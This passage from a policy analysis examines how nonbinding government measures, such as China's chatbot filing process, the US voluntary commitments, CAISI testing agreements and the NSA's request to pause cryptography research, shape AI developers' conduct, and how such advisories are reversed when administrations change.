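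Under Article 17, the filing follows earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, but in practice officials have built a much more demanding procedure for large models.

| | The 2022 filing rules | Practice for public chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| When the company files | Within 10 working days after launch | Before launch |
| What officials check | Whether the documents are complete | The documents, the safety measures and the model's answers |
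| How long it takes | Up to 30 working days | Often several months |
| What the company receives | A filing number | A filing number, without which it should not launch |

A company first tests its own model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which tests the model again before the national office makes the final decision. A 2024 technical standard calls for a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. These tests deal largely with political and other prohibited content, so a model could pass them and still be able to attack a computer network.

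Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August 2023, after completing the procedure. By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted 302 services. Companies that build an app on a model that has already completed the procedure go through a lighter registration.

#### The Administrative Licensing Law

China's Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 defines a licence by its effect, so an administrative body grants one whenever it examines an application and permits the applicant to carry on a particular activity. Under Articles 14 to 17, national legislation and the regulations or decisions of the State Council, the cabinet, can create licences. Local bodies have narrower powers to do so. Ministries cannot create licences through their own rules, but they can add detail to existing ones.

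China's filing process for large AI models looks like a licence that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had no power to create. A company applies, officials examine the model, and the company can launch it only after they accept the filing. In 2022 the State Council's General Office told ministries to stop "disguised licensing", which it defined as requiring approval under another name, such as filing or certification, for an activity not on the official list of licences. Ministries were to drop such procedures, change them or find a proper legal basis.

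In reply, officials can point to Article 23 of the Interim Measures, which deals separately with licences and says a provider needs one only where a law or State Council regulation requires it. This suggests that the filing in Article 17 is not a licence. The CAC similarly said in 2019 that filing under its system for blockchain services was only a registration and did not endorse a company or its products. Officials can also argue that the security assessment implements existing duties under the Cybersecurity Law.

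The text supports a filing of the kind described in the 2022 rules, which a company makes after launch and officials check for completeness. It offers much weaker support for requiring months of testing before launch. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mention AI and call for stronger safety supervision, but do not create a licence for chatbots.

Other defences are about results. The CAC described its approach in 2023 as "inclusive and prudent", and it softened the final measures after companies criticised a draft. The final text exempts research and internal uses that do not serve the Chinese public. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that foreign observers have overstated how restrictive Chinese AI rules are. In her account, the state used the rules to signal support for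 the industry's growth, and they gave the public little protection. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes China's AI rules as a series of steps from which regulators learn before attempting a broader law.

These arguments may show that the procedure is useful, and the number of accepted services suggests that it has not shut companies out. But they do not explain why the State Council could not give it a proper legal basis. A company also loses protections when officials call its licence a filing. Under the Licensing Law, an authority must normally decide within 20 working days, which can be extended by 10. If it refuses a licence, it must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal.

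A developer could in theory sue if the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) refused to approve its model. Chinese courts cannot annul a ministry's rules, though they can decline to apply one that conflicts with higher law. No major developer is known to have sued the CAC over a refusal, and any that did would still need the CAC's approval for its next model.

### The same advisory in three countries

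Suppose that, without a new law, a ministry in each country publishes a notice telling developers not to release a frontier model until the ministry approves it.

| | Britain | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the notice | Guidance, with no power to bind developers | Administrative guidance, lawful only as a request | Probably a disguised licence |
| If a developer ignores it | The ministry has no lawful penalty | The ministry may not retaliate | Officials may find grounds to suspend the service under other rules |
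| The developer's best claim | The notice misstates the law, or the minister lacks the power | Damages for pressure, once the developer has clearly refused | The notice conflicts with the Licensing Law |
| Who could make approval compulsory | Parliament, or ministers under a power from Parliament | The Diet | The national legislature or the State Council |

A British court, like an Indian one, would probably ask which statute allowed the ministry to impose the requirement. A Japanese court would look more closely at how officials behaved after the developer refused. In China, the notice would be clearly unlawful under the written law, but a developer would have little chance of getting a court to rule that way. The Chinese government could also supply the missing legal basis most easily, because the State Council can create a licence by its own decision, without a vote in the legislature.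 It has had little reason to do this quickly, since companies already wait for their filing numbers.

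## Whether developers follow measures that do not bind them

Court cases are poor evidence of how often companies follow guidance, because a company that follows it seldom sues. Interviews and compliance records are better. They suggest that companies follow some measures much more than others with the same legal status, and that compliance depends largely on what else a company needs from the government.

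### Why companies follow guidance

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo 2019), which draws on interviews with 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017. About a quarter were agency officials, nearly half worked in industry, and most of the others came from campaign groups and unions. The interviews covered the environment, food and drugs, workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, health care and banking.

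Companies often felt overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, but in some fields they felt very little. Four conditions accounted for most of the difference.

| Condition | Where it is strong | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Need for prior approval | Drug makers, which cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it | Pesticide makers after registration, which EPA can cancel only through a lengthy proceeding |
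| Repeated dealings | Banks, which typically face a long examination about once a year | Most employers, which workplace safety inspectors could visit about once a century |
| Internal compliance staff | Drug companies and banks | Companies with fewer than 500 to 1,000 employees, which rarely have a full-time safety officer |
| Cost of enforcement | Health-care providers, which risk triple damages and exclusion from Medicare | Most employers, whose workplace safety fines were often $3,000 to $5,000 |

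An agency's power to delay an approval can matter as much as its power to refuse one. Carmakers need an emissions certificate before they can ship a new model. A former EPA official said that carmakers did whatever the certifying office asked, because a wait of a year or two would let a competitor get ahead. By contrast, a paper mill that applies on time to renew its emissions permit can keep operating under the old one until EPA decides, so it can argue with the agency without shutting down.

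One agency can also press a firm to comply with another. When a bank resisted demands from the consumer finance regulator, a second regulator refused to let the bank grow until it settled. How far banks defer to regulators depends on how much money is at stake. One interviewee thought a bank would give up a $10 million or $20 million line of business to avoid antagonising its regulator, but might fight for one worth $100 million.

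Parrillo attributes most of the pressure to how Congress designed these systems and little to bad faith by officials. An AI developer could likewise find a request hard to refuse even if the official who made it intended no threat.

The study has two limits here. Parrillo found interviewees by asking well-connected people to recommend others, so the interviews help explain why companies comply but cannot be used to estimate how often they do. The agencies also had statutory powers over the companies they advised, whereas an office that asks a developer to delay a model may have no such powers.

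### The same conditions in AI

American developers need no approval to release a model, but they need export licences, contracts and data-centre permits. The condition is therefore formally weak, though after the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, developers can't be sure it will stay weak. Parrillo found that companies follow guidance more closely when they are unsure what the agency will accept.

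Leading developers deal with officials repeatedly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models often, and each release may mean another review. A start-up that releases one model a year has less reason to build a relationship with officials, and they may not know whom to call there.

Leading developers employ safety, security and policy staff who deal with government testers, but these employees may not always take the government's side. In workplace safety, experts at the largest companies often knew more than the agency and were more willing to question its guidance. AI researchers may be just as willing to question guidance from many federal offices. The NSA is an exception. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for weaknesses.

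The consequences of refusing are the hardest of Parrillo's conditions to assess, because any penalty would probably be indirect. Together, the conditions suggest that informal measures should work best on large American companies that sell closed models and deal with officials constantly.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

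Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

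The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.

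A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and describing security in detail might help thieves. Companies may also have earned points without changing what they did. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Fourteen got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of those made no models that produce either.

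Companies did less on commitments that offered them little commercial benefit. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, the indicator closest to pre-deployment oversight. They earned it through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

The results partly fit Parrillo's account. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. But the six may publish more, and some of the other ten don't mainly build models, so parts of the commitments hardly applied to them. The White House also created no way to monitor the companies. Without a record of their conduct before July 2023, nobody can tell how much of their later conduct the commitments caused.

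### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Companies went further at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Twenty signatories agreed to set a threshold at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. This is the closest voluntary promises have come to a rule on release, although each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has reached it.

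The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. This is the easiest breach to prove, because anyone can check whether a framework exists.

The quality of the published frameworks is harder to judge. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. The vague wording was a more serious problem for oversight, because it made it difficult to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had done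 what it promised.

In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a full account of its safety testing. Google had published a short document on the model about three weeks after the release, and maintained that it was honouring its commitments. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised public transparency but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so both sides could cite the text in their favour.

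### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with their developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

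These agreements have changed what companies do, since a developer has no ordinary business reason to give a government office an unreleased model. The agreements provide for testing but give CAISI no power to stop a launch.

For most unreleased American models, the public cannot tell what CAISI found or whether the developer changed anything. The institute and its British counterpart did publish findings on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024. CAISI has since published detailed reports on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which it could download without any agreement.

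In September 2025, OpenAI described one exception. CAISI's testers had found a way to take over sessions of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The testing was useful, but OpenAI already had strong reason to fix flaws that endangered its customers. If a company held back a profitable model because CAISI disliked the test results, that would be stronger evidence that nonbinding measures have practical force.

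In December 2026 VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If the report is right, informal review has much more force than the published record suggests, and the White House was wrong to say that companies alone decide on releases. But VandeHei names no models or companies, and the "several models" may include the two Anthropic models that Commerce restricted in June under a statute rather than through informal review.

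### The request to pause cryptography research

The most recent test concerns research. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

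The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the government, reportedly asked the companies to pause this work. No public order or statute backs the request, which also went further than the June executive order. That order does not tell companies what to study.

Accounts differ on whether the companies agreed:

- In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.
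- VandeHei wrote a day later that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.
- A Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, they said, and one of them dated Anthropic's pause to October.

The accounts can all be true, because not mentioning a pause is different from denying one. Reuters gives the most detail, and *The Information* and *The New York Times* had already reported pauses at OpenAI or Anthropic. A pause at all three companies looks likely, but none has publicly confirmed it. OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement, and the other two did not respond.

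If all three stopped, this would be some of the strongest evidence that American developers follow requests that do not bind them, because stopping set back their work. The Reuters sources described frustration among researchers and said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A company that publicly makes this argument while holding back its own research probably would not have chosen to hold back on its own.

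The companies also had unusual reasons to comply with the request. It came from the agency with the most expertise, it concerned work with no obvious paying customers, and a leak could have damaged the companies' own systems. OpenAI's Altman said on a podcast that the government should decide who sees such work and when, but he called encryption "a little bit of special case". A request to cancel a commercial launch would be a much harder test of whether the companies comply voluntarily.

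The NSA may not want to rely on requests for long. Geo News reports that the agency has shared proposed rules with the companies. Under the rules, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

### Developers out of reach

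A company can decline to take part, as Meta did with the EU's code of practice. The companies that most need supervision may be the least likely to accept it. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, told Parrillo that guidance could not stop fraudulent debt-settlement firms. The agency sued about 25 of them one by one, but many others carried on until it adopted a binding rule that made violations quick to prove.

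The August framework leaves out downloadable models. Even if officials asked to see one before release, they would have little to bargain with afterwards, because its developer does not need to keep a service running. A pesticide maker is in a similar position once its product is registered. An EPA official told Parrillo that such a company could answer a request with "thanks, we're not interested".

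Foreign developers may have no American contracts to lose and no staff in the United States. Some will also have to meet their own governments' demands, as Chinese chatbot companies do. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, said in Geo News that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that foreign companies would freely do the research that the NSA kept Americans from doing.

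### Whether a few leading companies are enough

Supporters of informal oversight can answer that it only needs to reach the handful of companies that build the most capable models, because a dangerous ability will usually appear in those models first. If those companies cooperate, officials will learn about the ability before anyone else can use it.

The cryptography findings support this argument as it applies to warnings. Two companies reported what they had found, and on 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to the new encryption standards. Officials could issue that warning without the cooperation of every developer in the world.

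Holding a capability back is harder. One of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. A delay as long as GPT-5.6's 13-day limited preview would fit well within that lead and give defenders time to fix particular software flaws. Replacing encryption takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. A 90-day lead counted from their statement would end in early March, and many hospitals, banks and governments will take longer to move than these two wealthy companies.

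A pause also uses up the lead it is meant to protect. If rivals kept working, a lead of nearly two months would last about two-thirds of a 90-day pause. The estimate of that lead is rough, however, and the gap in general ability may not match the gap in code-breaking. If the leaders are a year ahead in cryptography, their cooperation would gain far more time.

Theft could remove the lead. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The leading companies' cooperation is least reassuring about theft. When Wang and colleagues scored them, even the best had shown that they met only two of the three indicators for protecting model weights. The scores only run to the end of 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security since, but outsiders cannot check this.

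The argument also depends on the same companies remaining the leading developers. Officials would have to persuade each newcomer separately to comply. A newcomer that sold nothing to the government and published its model's weights would have few of the reasons for complying that Parrillo found.

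## What happens to advisories when governments change

A new government may withdraw a request that developers are already following. American administrations have often dropped their predecessors' guidance and executive orders on new technologies, sometimes on their first day in office. The offices and technical work behind these measures have tended to outlast the demands on companies.

| Measure | Date | What it required | How and when it ended | What survived |
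|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights | February 2012 | Nothing binding; seven principles for companies to adopt | Stalled in 2015, when a draft bill found no sponsors | Little at federal level |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | February 2014 | Nothing binding; a method for managing security risks | Still in use | The framework itself, which became compulsory for federal agencies in 2017 |
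| Federal Automated Vehicles Policy | September 2016 | Asked companies for a 15-point safety assessment | The Transportation Department replaced it in September 2017 | Twelve of the 15 topics, for optional public reports |
| Executive Order 13891 | October 2019 | Agencies had to put guidance online and label it non-binding | Biden revoked it on 20 January 2021 | A related Justice Department policy, which returned in 2025 |
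| OCC Interpretive Letter 1179 | November 2021 | National banks needed written non-objection before starting crypto-asset business | The OCC rescinded it on 7 March 2025 | Earlier letters permitting the business; ordinary supervision |
| FDIC letter FIL-16-2022 | April 2022 | Asked banks to give notice of crypto-asset business | The FDIC rescinded it on 28 March 2025 | Ordinary supervision |
| Federal Reserve letters SR 22-6 and SR 23-8 | August 2022 and August 2023 | Notice of crypto-asset business; non-objection for dollar tokens | The Federal Reserve rescinded both on 24 April 2025 | Ordinary supervision |
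| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Developers of the largest AI models had to report to the government | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | The federal AI testing institute, under a new name |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Export licences for advanced chips and some model weights | Commerce stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and repealed it in November 2026 | Two provisions on chips |

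All these measures attracted political attention. New governments leave much other agency guidance in place, so these cases are better evidence of how reversals happen than of how often they happen.

### Bank regulators and crypto-assets

Between 2021 and 2023, three federal bank regulators used letters, rather than a new statute or formal rule, to tell banks to notify them or wait for their consent before dealing in crypto-assets such as bitcoin. This is the closest American parallel to demanding pre-deployment approval for AI through an advisory.

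The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had at first encouraged banks' crypto business. In three letters between July 2020 and January 2021, during Trump's first term, it told banks that they could hold crypto-assets for customers, keep the dollar reserves behind stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value) and use blockchains for payments. Under Biden, the OCC left those letters in place but added a condition. In *Interpretive Letter #1179* (2021), its chief counsel told banks to describe their plans in writing and not to start until their supervisors replied that they did not object. A bank had to show that it could manage risks such as hacking, fraud and money laundering. Banks already in the business did not have to apply.

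The chief counsel presented this as a clarification of existing law, much as India's technology ministry did with its AI advisory. National banks may carry on only "the business of banking", and the OCC reasoned that an activity falls outside that business if the particular bank cannot conduct it safely. *UnSound*, a critique by the law firm White & Case, called the letter a backwards way of creating new law. It objected that the OCC does not routinely require advance clearance and had not explained why banks needed it for activities the agency had already found lawful. The OCC still had a stronger legal basis than the Indian ministry, because Congress has given it power to stop unsafe practices at the banks it supervises.

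The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, formally asked only for notice. But it also sent some banks "pause letters" asking them not to start or expand crypto-asset business while it reviewed their plans. It sent the first in March 2022, a month before it published the notice procedure. According to the FDIC inspector general's report *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), 96 banks had expressed interest in crypto-assets or were already active by January 2023. The FDIC had not set a deadline for its reviews or defined when a review was over. When one bank asked for approval, the FDIC answered that its procedure did not provide for a formal non-objection, but still asked the bank not to proceed until it received feedback.

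Winston & Strawn's *Federal Reserve Withdraws Crypto-Asset Guidance* (2025) describes two letters from the Federal Reserve. The first, in August 2022, told the banks it supervised to give notice before any crypto-asset activity. The second, a year later, added a non-objection procedure for dollar tokens, a kind of stablecoin.

#### Whether the banks obeyed

Most of the banks seem to have dropped their plans. In February 2025, shortly before a court deadline, the FDIC (2025) released 175 documents on its dealings with banks, having already released 25 pause letters to 24 institutions. Travis Hill, its new acting chairman, said that banks had faced repeated requests for information and months of silence, and that the vast majority "simply stopped trying". Hill had long criticised the policy, so his account is not neutral. But in 2023, under the previous leadership, the inspector general had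 also found that some recipients of pause letters had dropped their plans or left the FDIC's supervision, though the number is redacted in the published report.

Some banks may have lost interest for other reasons. The total value of crypto-assets fell from $3 trillion in November 2021 to $1.2 trillion in April 2023, which would have made the business less attractive even without a regulator's letter. The documents are good evidence that officials discouraged banks, but they don't show how much of the effect came from the letters and how much from the market.

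#### The withdrawals

All three regulators had withdrawn their letters by the end of April 2025. In the OCC's one-page *Interpretive Letter 1183* (2025), the acting comptroller wrote that staff had gained experience with crypto-assets, that the non-objection procedure was "no longer necessary" and that ending it would reduce burdens on banks. The FDIC (2025) told banks they could take up permissible activities without its prior approval. The Federal Reserve Board (2025) said it would no longer expect notice and would monitor crypto-asset business through normal supervision. The regulators had issued the letters without a comment period and did not have to hold one before withdrawing them.

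Jerome Powell was chairman of the Federal Reserve both when it issued the two letters and when it withdrew them. Fintech and Digital Assets' *FRB Rescinds Previous Guidance Regarding Crypto Activities in the Banking Sector* (2025) links the withdrawal to a letter that French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, had sent Powell three weeks earlier. An advisory can therefore be vulnerable to a change in political climate even at an agency with some independence from the president.

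The regulators kept their ordinary powers over banks, and some of the caution remained. Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Withdraw Crypto-Asset Guidance for Banks* advised banks to consider seeking regulators' informal feedback even though they no longer needed approval. A developer might likewise seek informal feedback after an AI advisory is withdrawn.

In July 2025, three months after the last withdrawal, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which will require official approval to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. A regulator must decide within 120 days of receiving a substantially complete application, or the application counts as approved. The Act therefore restored the requirement to seek consent for one part of the business, but with a deadline, which the FDIC's pause letters had lacked.

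### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. Most of its instructions were to federal agencies, but one part applied to private companies. That part relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defence.

The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about:

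- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from intruders;
- who owned the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Companies that acquired or operated very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order required developers to report safety test results, and it gave no official the power to refuse a launch. It is often remembered as stricter. For example, PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, writes that the order required developers to conduct safety tests before release.

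In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce was using the Defense Production Act to obtain these reports. That September BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, proposed a regulation that would have made reporting quarterly, but had not adopted it when Biden left office. If it had, the next administration would have had to repeal the regulation separately.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, in a document that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The new administration called the requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", PPC Land reports. The revocation did not automatically undo everything agencies had done under the order. Three days later, Trump told officials to review those actions and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. Officials could therefore keep what they found useful, including the government's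 AI testing institute.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies, and to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Unlike an advisory, it was a binding rule under the Export Control Reform Act. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

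Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it was abandoning the rule. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said that Kessler had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and that a regulation formalising the repeal would follow. Commerce said in the web version that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

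That difference mattered when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the release. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process of repealing the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO agreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, that Commerce had not yet repealed the rule. But it found that the decision not to enforce the rule against anyone was itself a rule, because it suspended the obligations of all companies covered. Under the Congressional Review Act, Commerce should have submitted that decision to Congress before it took effect.

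Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026) six days later. *The Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey, 2024) explains that Congress treats such a publication as a substitute for the agency's own submission, which lets members use a special procedure to vote on a resolution overturning the action. This is a weak check on a president's own policy, since the president can veto the resolution.

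Companies had to decide how to treat a rule that was in force but not enforced. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, so a later administration could in theory pursue companies for exports made while the rule was not enforced. A company would answer that it had relied on the department's announcement.

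The formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule took 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on a specialist blog. BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced new chip controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS removed the control on model weights but kept both a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of an older rule on chips made abroad with American technology.

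Administrative procedure does not explain the delay, because export rules are exempt from notice and comment and this one took effect the day BIS published it. The department could probably have repealed the Diffusion Rule in 2025 but took until late 2026 to settle on new controls. The case shows that a binding rule is not always safe from a change of government, since one press release removed this rule's practical force before most of its duties had begun. Its legal status still made some difference, because it gave Congress's auditors something to examine and left companies possibly liable, whereas the crypto letters ceased to apply.

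### Self-driving cars

The Transportation Department's Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016 is an earlier example from another fast-developing technology. The department asked companies to submit a safety assessment covering 15 topics, including cybersecurity, crash protection and how the car would hand control back to a driver. For new systems, it wanted the assessment at least four months before testing on public roads. The department acknowledged that it had no power to approve self-driving cars before sale, and discussed whether Congress should grant it.

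The department replaced the policy a year later, under Trump. The new guidance covered 12 topics, dropping privacy, ethics, and vehicle registration and certification. It invited companies to publish a self-assessment, stated that doing so was voluntary, and removed the wait before testing. The original policy was not in place long enough to show whether companies would have complied. Congress did not enact the approval power.

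A later measure in the same field lasted longer. In June 2021 the department's road safety agency used a statutory power to order companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Trump's second administration relaxed the reporting requirements in 2025 but kept the order. The statute made the duty enforceable, and the order produced crash data that the agency could use regardless of its policy on new technology. The new leadership had less reason to keep the earlier arrangement, under which companies promised to submit an assessment before testing.

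### Guidance about guidance

Presidents have also reversed each other on how agencies may use guidance. In Executive Order 13891, signed in October 2019, Trump told agencies to publish their guidance documents in a searchable database, state that the documents were not binding, and seek public comment on the most significant ones. If an agency followed the order, it could no longer surprise companies with guidance they had never seen.

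Biden revoked Trump's order on agency guidance on his first day, in Executive Order 13992, saying agencies needed flexibility to deal with problems such as the pandemic and climate change. The Justice Department's own policy also changed with each administration. In 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions barred the department from using guidance to create binding standards. Merrick Garland withdrew that policy in 2021, arguing that it had made useful guidance too hard to issue, and Pam Bondi reinstated it in a February 2025 memo.

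Rules like these could help an AI developer because they require officials to admit that an advisory is only advice. But each was an internal instruction that the next administration could cancel, and Trump's order gave companies no right to enforce it in court. Bondi's memo covers only the Justice Department, so it would not stop the Commerce Department or the White House from calling a developer.

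### How long executive orders last

Political scientists have studied the survival of executive orders more systematically. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) examines revocations between 1937 and 2013 to find out why some orders last longer than others. It uses survival analysis to estimate the risk, for each year an order is still in force, that a president will revoke it. The analysis also estimates how much that risk varies with features of the order, such as its legal basis, and with changing conditions, such as who is president.

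Her predictors include the ideological distance between the president who signed an order and the one now in office, whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress, and whether the order rested on statutory authority. She also considers election years, inflation and the president's popularity. Knowt's *Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, a set of unsigned study notes on the article, reports that statutory authority cuts the risk of revocation by about 30 percent and that divided government when the president signs the order cuts it by about 20 percent. Such notes are at best a rough guide to the size of the effects.

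In 1986 President Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, roughly 23 percent of the revocations in the data. Most of the orders were obsolete, so revoking them had little to do with ideology. The main effects are weaker without these revocations.

About three-quarters of all executive orders have never been revoked, and new presidents used to be selective: George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, and Barack Obama nine of Bush's. But many surviving orders are routine or have already served their purpose. Presidents are much more likely to revoke orders containing requests that a powerful industry dislikes.

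Executive Order 14110 had a statutory basis but lasted less than 15 months. The 2026 order on frontier models has no comparable basis, so it has less legal protection against a hostile successor. It may have more political protection, because it imposes no duties and leading developers helped shape the framework under it.

*Persistent Unilateral Action* argues that a president's order can last by changing the balance of power among interest groups. If an order strengthens its beneficiaries and softens the opposition, a later president may find it harder to revoke. In AI, the beneficiaries might include security firms that receive models early as trusted partners, or developers that have already paid for the necessary staff and secure facilities. They might defend the review because smaller competitors would find it harder to join. Their support would help the arrangement last without making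 it fairer or safer.

### Why courts seldom prevent a reversal

American law limits how abruptly agencies can change policy. The leading case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The FCC had tolerated isolated swear words on television for years, then decided in 2004 that a single one could be indecent. It applied the new policy to two awards shows that Fox had broadcast before the change. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the agency had explained the change well enough.

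Under the Court's undemanding test, an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy, show that the statute permits the new policy, and give good reasons for it. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old. It needs a fuller explanation only if it now relies on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. Three years later the Court set aside the findings against Fox because the company could not have known about the new policy when it broadcast the shows. An exporter accused of ignoring the Diffusion Rule during its period of non-enforcement could make a similar argument.

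*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) went further in protecting an informal policy. The case concerned a 2012 memo that let people brought to the United States unlawfully as children apply to stay and work. Congress had never enacted the programme, and the department had adopted it without notice and comment. It covered about 700,000 people by 2017, when the Trump administration tried to end it.

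The Supreme Court blocked the attempt by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the department could end the programme but found it had not done so properly. Officials had concluded that offering benefits such as work permits was unlawful, but had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without them. They had also ignored how far people had relied on the programme when they enrolled in degrees, started businesses or bought homes. About half a million people still had its protection in 2025, 13 years after the memo.

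*Regents* shows that an administration can create something durable with a memo. It would rarely help an advisory that restrains AI developers, for several reasons:

- **Few people could sue.** The people in *Regents* stood to lose protection and work permits. A developer that no longer has to wait for consent has lost nothing, and a member of the public who fears an unreviewed model would struggle to show a specific injury.
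- **The withdrawal may not be reviewable.** If an advisory was never final agency action because it had no legal effect, cancelling it has no legal effect either.
- **Companies have less to rely on.** Agencies usually warn that guidance may change. The OCC also exempted banks already in the crypto-asset business when it tightened its policy, so they had little reason to complain that it had disrupted their plans.
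- **The president is outside the Administrative Procedure Act.** Nobody could use *Fox* or *Regents* to demand better reasons for revoking Executive Order 14110.
- **A win may only buy time.** The agency can write a better explanation and try again.

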